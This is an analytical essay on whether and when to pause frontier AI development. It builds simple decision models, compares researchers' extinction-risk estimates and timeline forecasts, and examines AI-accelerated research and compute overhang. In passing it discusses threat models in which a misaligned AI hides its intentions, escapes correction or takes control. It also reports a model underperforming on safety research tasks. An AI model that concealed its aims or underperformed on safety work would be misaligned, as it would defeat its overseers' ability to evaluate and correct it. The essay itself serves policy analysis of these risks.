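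They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that come next in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A score of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words, so lower scores are better. A model cannot easily fake its score by deliberately doing badly on a few questions, but the score does not show whether the model can do anything dangerous. OpenAI wants the safeguards at the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, since this has become harder as models have improved.

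The post doesn't include values for the limits. Parekh points out that it also names no enforcer, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. In a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### Would Amodei support a pause that bound everyone?

Amodei rejects a pause because of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz, taking up a request from Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still say no.

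If China and every other relevant country also stopped, the argument about authoritarian states would disappear, except for the worry that one of them might cheat. Someone with no other objection would then support the pause, as Alexander does.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long pause would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. But he accepts some delay for safety, and wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. How much more delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If developers can make the risk very small with a year or two of slower progress, a ten-year pause would postpone the cures and do little more to reduce the risk. If MIRI is right, continuing would not provide the cures for long, because AI would kill everyone.

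The argument therefore depends mostly on Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely. He concedes this by promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that they could. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes it, or of how he would find out in time if he was wrong.

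## How large the risk is and what a delay would be worth

Some people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely do not campaign for a pause, and some who think it fairly unlikely do. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let R₀ be the chance of catastrophe without a pause and R₁ the chance with one. Let Δp be the amount by which a campaign raises the chance of a pause. Let H be the harm the campaign does to other safety work, for example by costing researchers the goodwill of companies they hope to influence. The gain from campaigning, measured in risk removed, is

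G = Δp × (R₀ − R₁) − H

Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 30% to 15%, and a campaign would raise the chance of a pause by 2 percentage points. The campaign would remove 2% of 15 points, or 0.3 points of risk. If it also set back other safety work enough to add 0.5 points of risk, it would do more harm than good. A campaign that raised the chance of a pause by 10 points would remove 1.5 points of risk, more than the same setback would add.

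The numbers are only illustrations, as are the four people in this table:

| | Rise in the chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Harm to other safety work | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 points | 30% | 15% | 0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Ben | 2 points | 30% | 15% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Cara | 10 points | 80% | 65% | 0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Dana | 10 points | 80% | 78% | 0.5 points | −0.3 points |

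Ana and Ben agree about the danger and what a pause would achieve, and disagree only about whether governments would respond to a campaign. Cara is far more pessimistic than Ana, but both support the campaign because they think a pause would cut the risk by 15 percentage points. Dana is as worried as Cara but thinks a pause would mostly postpone the disaster, so she puts her effort elsewhere.

H could also be negative. A campaigner might think that demands for a halt make moderate regulation look reasonable and so help other safety work even if no pause happens.

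### What people estimate

Katja Grace led a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

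One survey question asks AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it from the 2023 round. In the latest round the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The latest answers vary widely, and *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts their quartiles at 1%, 10% and 25%.

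The survey also asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A slower pace was chosen by 34%, a faster one by 34%, and the current one by 29%. Yet 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If the respondents to the two questions were similar, at least one researcher in six thought the risk was that high and still did not choose a slower pace.

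Many people who work on the problem give higher estimates of the risk than the median researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that autumn. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

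Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more in a video interview series from the nonprofit Palisade Research, and called his own figure absurdly high. A Czech report on the series, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, adds that he would leave his job if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older, second-hand estimates from other people and warns that these people mean different things by "doom".

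| Person | Figure | What they favour | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | An immediate worldwide halt | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Holly Elmore | 50–60% | A global pause by treaty | Her 2026 interview with Shapira |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Companies stopping, unilaterally if necessary | SMARTmania |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | A worldwide pause in principle, scaling policies in practice (2023) | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
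| Paul Christiano | 46% | A pause in frontier algorithmic progress (2026) | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Scott Alexander | 25% | A coordinated pause, but not a unilateral one | His own 2026 estimate |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A slower pace without a pause | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

The top of Amodei's range for the risk is the same as Alexander's estimate, yet they disagree about whether a pause is desirable. Elmore and Karnofsky also give similar estimates, but only Elmore chose to campaign for a pause.

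### Why the numbers are hard to check

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on a hundred such days, but nobody can check extinction estimates this way. Governments have to justify limiting people's freedom, and the essay argues that these estimates are too unreliable to provide that justification. It does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

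The 10% estimate has no validated method behind it, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement. This is a weaker reason to continue development, because Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risk "very small" also lacks a validated method.

The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round inflated the danger. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reported by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Those researchers could still consider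 extinction a serious possibility, because somebody can give it a 10% chance and worry more about other things from day to day.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, since those companies now publish less. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, and one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. At a public event at Harvard, a self-selected audience gave a median estimate of about 50% before the discussion began. Grace thinks critics underestimate how robust her survey is, but no survey can show that researchers who build AI are good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

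Figures also change as people repeat them. Scher cited the survey's median to TVW as the chance that AI kills everyone, leaving out permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and restates it a few lines later as "by 2030".

A more basic problem for a decision about pausing is that the model requires the risk both with and without a pause, but most people give a single figure that averages over the two. If Ana thinks a pause has a 20% chance of happening, her overall figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15%, or 27%. A low estimate might therefore come from somebody who expects governments to step in, as a reader of *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out in a comment. Citing that estimate as a reason for governments not to step in would be a mistake.

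Williams' 70% is closer to the right input for the model, because he assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Harvard organisers also put the word "unimpeded" in their question, which may explain part of that audience's pessimism.

An MIT study of June 2026 asked experts how much action would help, though it set a much lower bar for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such harm by 2030. All their estimates fell when they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, but five stayed above 10%. The experts evidently thought partial measures would help but not be enough. IDM also reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

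### How many years safety needs

How much a pause would lower the risk depends on how long it lasts and how quickly researchers make progress. In late 2026 Amodei hoped one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thought safety would take many years.

They may also disagree about how the benefit of delay grows with time. Suppose alignment is a single research problem with a constant yearly chance of being solved, and a 50% chance of being solved within five years. Two extra years give a 24% chance of success, and ten years give 75%. If there are instead four independent problems of this kind, and superintelligence is safe only if researchers solve them all, the chance of success is 0.3% after two years, 32% after ten and 77% after twenty.

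People who have a single problem in mind will think the first years of delay are the most valuable, so even a modest slowdown is worth a lot, while those who have several problems in mind will think a short delay achieves almost nothing. Amodei's optimism fits the first view better and Lifland's estimate fits the second. Both views simplify how research works, since researchers may find partial solutions that lower the risk, and a year may be worth more if they can study stronger models.

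Amodei mentions that the extra time would also let the public deliberate about how society should use AI. That benefit would exist even if alignment turned out to be easy.

The measures he has proposed may not provide the year or two that he asks for. On Lifland's estimates, even the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year. Häggström did a simpler calculation for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, optimistically assuming that once AI systems begin improving themselves, it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then add up to 84 days. Lifland's model gives a shorter delay, and one reason to expect less than 84 days is that research can continue with older models during each wait.

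Amodei thinks a delay of one or two years would be enough, but the waiting periods he has put numbers on are too short to provide it. The capability thresholds he wants an agency to enforce could add the rest, though how much they would add depends on where those thresholds are set, which he has not specified. If Lifland is right, even two years would leave most of the work undone.

### What waiting would cost

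Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI can cure most major diseases as soon as he expects, a long delay would cost many lives. The model can include this as a cost C, measured in the same units as the risk:

G = Δp × (R₀ − R₁ − C) − H

Suppose a pause would remove 15 percentage points of risk but do harm equivalent to 5 points. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points then gains the equivalent of 1 point, minus any harm the campaign does to other work. If the pause's harms exceed 15 points, the campaign is a mistake even if it is certain to succeed. When Amodei calls a pause "infeasible", he means that Δp, the increase in its chance, is small. When he calls it "undesirable", he means that it would do more harm than the risk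 it removed.

How much would be lost by pausing depends partly on facts, such as how soon advanced AI would cure diseases and how much of that work existing models could do during a pause. It also depends on whose interests count.

Suppose only people alive today count, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, immediately ends death from disease and old age. These assumptions are about as favourable to speed as any could be. If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, going ahead now gives everyone a 70% chance of reaching that future. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 7.5% of people now alive would die during a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk to 15%, the average person's chance would be 0.925 × 0.85, or about 79%. Even on these assumptions, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it brought the risk below about 24%.

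A much longer pause, such as one of fifty years, fails the same test. More than 30% of the people now alive would die before it ended, so the average person's chance would fall below 70% even if the pause removed the risk entirely.

The longest acceptable pause could be a few decades or millions of years, depending on whether future people count as much as present ones. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his contribution to the 2023 debate, cites an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made two decades earlier. Bostrom concluded that if what matters is the total amount of good in a future that could spread across galaxies, a delay of over 10 million years might be justified to lower the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

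Barnett identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion:

- Twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good.
- Replacing everyone alive with different people who carried on our work would not be bad in itself.
- The civilisation that eventually spread through space would be just as valuable after a long delay.
- Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now.

Most of these are ethical, but the one about civilisation after a long delay is partly factual. Barnett points out that it is in tension with the worry about misaligned AI, because if human values are fragile enough for AI developers to get them disastrously wrong, thousands of years of cultural change might spoil them too. A pause advocate can answer that people could notice and correct slow changes in their own culture, but might be unable to correct a superintelligence that had taken control.

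In 2026 Bostrom returned to the timing of superintelligence, considering the prospects of each person now alive as well as those of humanity as a whole. He compares developing it to having a risky operation for severe heart disease. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, while the patient may die without surgery. Waiting may still make sense, especially if surgeons are learning quickly and the patient can expect to live for several more years.

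### A pause that never ends

Barnett worried most that a pause would never be lifted. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that an open-ended legal restriction would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoria have ended quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, but others have become bans. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Restrictions that fall short of a ban can have the same effect. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that the country's nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990.

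Barnett chose these examples, so they show that a temporary stop can become permanent but not how often that happens. His argument about how an AI pause would end is more troubling for pause advocates. If the main danger is that an AI will hide its intentions, he doubts anyone could prove a system safe in six months, or perhaps even in decades or centuries. A pause that required such proof would continue by default. Pause advocates could choose a weaker condition, such as broad scientific agreement that the risk is low, but they would have to accept some risk when the pause ended.

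How much this should worry people depends on how bad a permanent stop would be. Suppose again that a pause cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, but that it might never end. If a permanent stop were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worse than no pause once the chance that it became permanent passed about 18%. If a permanent stop were half as bad, the threshold would be about 43%. If it were a tenth as bad, the pause would be worthwhile even if it were certain to be permanent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity spreading through the galaxies might consider a permanent stop as bad as extinction, but most people would probably find a world with today's medicine and AI much better than extinction.

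Grace considers a permanent stop unlikely, and Barnett himself gives a reason to think that AI development would resume after a stop. He argues that any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich, and that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make breaking it easier every year. In his view, maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. If so, a pause without one would eventually fail. He lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became lasting bans, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned tests above ground.

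A pause that ended because one country cheated would give that country the lead, and a police state that prevented cheating could damage institutions long after the pause ended. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how a long pause might end than as evidence that it would last forever.

### What would change minds

Amodei could move towards supporting a stop if companies slowed down for a year or two to work on alignment and outside evaluators still could not tell whether a new model was safe. Lifland would have reason to accept a shorter delay if researchers found a way to check a model's aims that kept working as models became more capable. A shorter delay would also make China's cooperation less important.

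Barnett wrote in 2023 that arguments for catastrophe were too abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. He was impressed that GPT-4 seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality. But he agreed that a global police state would be better than a catastrophe that was clearly imminent, so evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems could change his mind. Pause advocates could also answer part of his worry by proposing a pause with a built-in end, such as a law that expires after five years unless legislators vote to renew it, although it might lapse before the research was finished.

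Better evidence about the risk would not settle how long to wait. If everyone agreed that the risk was 30% and that a fifty-year pause would remove it, someone who counted only people alive today could still reject the pause, while someone who gave future generations equal weight would accept it.

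## When a pause would need to begin

People who expect superintelligence soon do not all want a pause soon. In November 2026 Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, as thezvi reports, and he called for a pause in algorithmic progress. Amodei also expects great danger within a year or so but rejects a pause.

The sooner superintelligence is expected, the more urgent a pause becomes and the less likely a campaign for one is to succeed in time. Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate. Ana and Ben both expect superintelligence in 2027. Ana wants governments to order an emergency stop now, while Ben gives up on governments and works on safety techniques inside an AI company. Cara and Dana both expect it in 2045. Cara campaigns for a treaty because there is time to get one, and Dana waits until the danger is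 clearer.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for all of the company's research staff, with the best human researchers in the world as the standard of comparison. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at almost every mental task.

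According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months to April. In August the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to get such a date. Let U₀ be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, U₁ the factor at which an automated coder would exist, and d the time it takes for U − 1 to double. The wait is then

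d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and d = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. If d is three and a half months, as a correction to Anthropic's staff surveys implied, the date moves to late 2027.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of new evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. The Forecasting Research Institute had given much later dates that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but it questioned its panel in April and May, before that evidence existed.

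| Forecaster | What the forecast is of | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz (thezvi), November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
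| Christiano (thezvi), November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | No slowing down |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The first two rows are forecasts of what happens if nobody intervenes, so a campaigner cannot use them to judge whether governments will act. The last row sets a much higher bar than the first, since an AI could take over AI research and still be worse at law than a good lawyer.

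The record of past forecasts gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. But the AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. In August it judged that progress was 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, but its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration it believed it was seeing by November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

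### How much AI research AI already does

The evidence that moved Lifland's group came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that their plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that they roughly estimated AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration.

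If AI has doubled the overall pace of capabilities growth, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and only algorithmic progress accelerates, its pace has to triple to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for a speedup in algorithmic progress of two to three times.

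Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour L and on computing power for experiments E. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to √(L × E). Making progress two to three times faster with the same E therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, and their closeness to Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence.

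There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic supplied the data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR warned that its benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also thought that further automation could make the figure too low.

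Anthropic's other measure is more directly self-reported. In September the company estimated, from ratings made by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Data from other companies are less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's earlier trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers choose clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

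Both findings could be right. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used models mostly as assistants, and an assistant can save a lot of time without finishing a long project alone. But forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher depend on models eventually working alone, and OpenAI's data are better evidence about that. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not released anything as detailed, so the findings could also differ because the companies do.

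### Why some people would wait

Advocates of waiting favour what Alexander called a surgical pause, just before AI becomes dangerous, when the best models can help with the research. They assume that the time available for pausing is limited. A country that leads its rivals by nine months can use up that lead in 2023 or in 2027, but not in both. A coordinated pause does not use up a lead, but if governments stopped development and nothing alarming turned up, voters might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse another.

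Waiting may also make a pause easier to obtain. The post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says researchers were still optimistic a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public and much gloomier afterwards. Its author, who supported a pause but had become warier of one, thought some kind of slowdown was now pretty likely.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect a far worse incident to have a larger effect. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they imagine an AI-caused power failure that lasts a month and kills two million people, after which Trump meets Xi directly to get China to stop. The two countries could not yet verify each other's compliance, and the Harrises want enforcement tools ready before such a disaster.

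Dickens, who wants a pause as soon as possible, accepts that job losses could have a similar effect. The public already dislikes AI and would dislike it more if it took people's jobs, and this might create enough pressure to outweigh the money at stake. He hopes so, but does not want to rely on it.

The case for waiting could fail if fear made it easy to pause indefinitely once everybody saw the danger, much as fear of nuclear war has restrained governments. There would then be no need to save pause time for later. It could also fail if only people can do safety research, because its results are so hard to check. Capable models would then speed up capabilities research but not safety research. Mowshowitz observes in *AI #194* (thezvi) that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which gives this second worry some support.

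Waiting would also fail if AI became dangerous before it could speed up research much. METR's finding is evidence against this, since Anthropic's models have apparently sped up the company's research a great deal without taking control of anything. But they sped up capabilities research. A model that could double the speed of alignment research might be much more dangerous than today's models, and the good behaviour of weaker models would be poor evidence of how it would behave.

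### Why a late pause might not happen

Besides economic pressure and the difficulty of catching cheats, Dickens worries that technology able to replace human labour could change society so much that earlier plans would no longer work.

Economic pressure against a pause is already building. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the sale could be the largest ever. Once a company has shareholders who paid for future growth, a pause costs them money. The military stakes are growing too. Cotra expects that AI systems produced by a rapid feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly. A government that believed her would have reason to fear stopping while behind a rival, as well as reason to fear continuing.

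Christiano adds that a late pause carries a risk of theft. If companies built very powerful systems and then delayed using them for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal the systems or the methods for building them. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. A pause that began before such a system existed would not depend on the company's security in the same way.

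People could also fail to recognise when a pause needs to begin. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as capabilities advancing, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read only the redacted, published version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. If informed people disagree about whether a company has met a threshold that it defined itself, a pause that depends on such a threshold may start late.

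Outsiders also see the evidence late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration came from unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

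AI-run research may then reach a dangerous threshold before a government can decide to pause. Suppose the threshold is four years away at the old pace. If progress stays at twice that pace, the threshold arrives in two years. If the pace also keeps doubling every year, it arrives in about fifteen months. A government that needs two years to pass a law would just make the deadline in the first case and miss it by nine months in the second. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times.

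### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been premature

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, whereas Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn plenty from the models of the time. He also worried that someone might steal a model and that new techniques might later make it more dangerous, so even slightly larger models added to the risk (*We're Not Ready*).

No catastrophe has come from the models built since, which suggests that a six-month pause would not have prevented one by now. It would mainly have delayed later events. If everything since had happened six months later, the industry would have reached December 2026 with the abilities it actually had in June, and the Hugging Face attack would still be to come. But researchers would have spent the extra six months with GPT-4 instead of today's models, and companies might have caught up quickly using computing power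 they had built up during the pause. Amodei is probably right that six months would be more useful now.

That objection does not apply to a pause without a fixed end. Many who campaigned in 2023 wanted development to stop for years, and such a pause would still be in force today. It would have covered the whole period that Lifland and Christiano now fear, but researchers would not have had the models that Amodei considers so useful to study.

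A long pause in 2023 would have needed public support that did not exist. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who became alarmed about AI that spring and later worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Shapira (2026) that she still finds it confusing that nobody around her had the same realisation. Three and a half years later, she said, several of her friends outside the field were reaching her conclusions. A few friends are weak evidence about public opinion, but the delay suggests why someone might start a campaign well before it can succeed.

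People who give early warnings can also lose some credibility. Mowshowitz expects critics to use an uneventful 2027 to dismiss everyone who thought superintelligence might arrive that year, even those who gave it less than a 50% chance. A campaign that depends on a date is especially vulnerable to this kind of dismissal.

### What would move each side

Someone who wants to wait before pausing has to believe that people will recognise when a pause is needed. They would have reason to worry if Anthropic's promised report on its own acceleration confirms METR's estimate, or if outside evaluators find similar acceleration at OpenAI and Google. They would have more reason to worry if even evaluators with full access cannot agree whether a company has crossed its own threshold, or if AI keeps speeding up capabilities research while doing little for alignment.

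Someone who wants a pause now because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should feel less urgency if companies do not slow down and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz says this would surprise but not shock him. Evidence could arrive sooner. If the real tasks that OpenAI's systems can finish alone stay short through 2027 while Anthropic's benchmark scores keep climbing, Naam's interpretation will look better than Cotra's. Such evidence would matter less to Elmore, whose case for a halt does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

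## Whether progress would jump once a pause ended

A pause on large training runs would not necessarily stop the improvements that make larger runs possible. Chip designers could keep improving their products, companies could keep building data centres, and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers might put several years of these improvements into a single model. This unused potential is called a compute overhang, and some critics think it would make a temporary pause worse than none. The argument runs like this:

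1. A law or agreement limits how much computation developers may use to train a model.
2. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the limit lasts.
3. The limit ends, and developers train a model far more capable than any before it.
4. Researchers have little time to find and fix the problems that appear at each level of capability.

The third step can fail in two ways. Zach Stein-Perlman explains in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

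### Belrose's and Shah's versions

Belrose's 2023 argument against a pause relied mostly on chips continuing to improve during it. The Future of Life Institute's letter and PauseAI's main proposal did not call for limits on research into better chips. She thought chips would be politically harder to restrict than training runs, because consumer electronics and scientific computing use the same kind of chip. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

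Belrose cared about this because she thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps. If each model is only modestly stronger than the last, researchers can study its behaviour, correct it, and use well-tested older models to help align the next one. She expected progress to be gradual by default, because each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computation, but she thought a pause would let developers make a very large increase all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt she opposes, but they agree that a sudden jump is dangerous, because developers may get only one chance to align a system much more capable than they are.

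Shah's version of the argument includes algorithms as well as chips. In reply to Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI, he wrote that improvements in both would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over after a slowdown. In the 2023 debate he assumed that the resources needed to destroy the world fall about threefold every year, so regulators would have to lower a cap on training runs at the same rate. A cap that started at 10^26 arithmetic operations would fall to about 10^20 after twelve years, and AI Impacts notes that runs of that size are much harder to monitor. Shah expected that governments would eventually replace the cap with some other system, or that somebody would break it and build advanced AI anyway.

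Shah thought this objection was weaker against the conditional pause he preferred, partly because he expected progress to be slower by the time it took effect. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by October 2026, which is evidence against that expectation.

### How large the jump could be

Suppose the computation used in the largest training run would have grown fivefold a year, but governments cap it for three years and restrain nothing else. Once the cap ended, developers could do a run up to 5³ = 125 times larger than it allowed. If algorithms also improved, so that each year the same result took a third as much computation as the year before, the gain would be multiplied by another 3³ = 27. The first run after the pause could then be equivalent to one 3,375 times larger than the cap allowed.

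This is an upper limit, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. A cap on computation would still let developers train new models below the cap, and those models would use better algorithms as soon as researchers found them. Progress would slow but not stop, and the algorithms would add little to the jump when the pause ended. They would add the full factor of 27 only if the pause allowed research on them but barred developers from using them in new models.

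Most of the factor of 125 would come from spending. On Belrose's trend, the computation a dollar buys grows by about 32% a year, which multiplies it by 2.3 in three years. Growth of 40% a year would multiply it by only 2.7. At the 32% rate, the remaining factor of about 54 would have to come from companies buying more chips and using them for longer, which they might not do if they are not allowed to use the chips for training.

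A pause that banned large experiments would also slow algorithmic research. In Cotra's model, cutting the computing power for experiments by three-quarters would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, so three years of progress would amount to a factor of 5.2 instead of 27. But if AI tools meanwhile did the work of three more research teams of the same size, labour would quadruple and progress would return to its old speed.

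The table shows how much progress a three-year pause would leave for developers to use under different assumptions. Ordinary progress here means that computation grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, or fifteenfold combined.

| What accumulates during the pause | Size of the jump | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and algorithms, both at the old pace | 3,375 times | 3 years |
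| Better chips for the same money, and algorithms at the old pace | 62 times | 18 months |
| Better chips for the same money, and algorithms at half pace | 12 times | 11 months |
| Better chips for the same money only | 2.3 times | 4 months |

If developers normally trained a new generation of models every six months, the jump in the second row would equal three generations of progress at once, and safety researchers would get no chance to study the two in between. The jump in the last row is smaller than the usual difference between consecutive generations.

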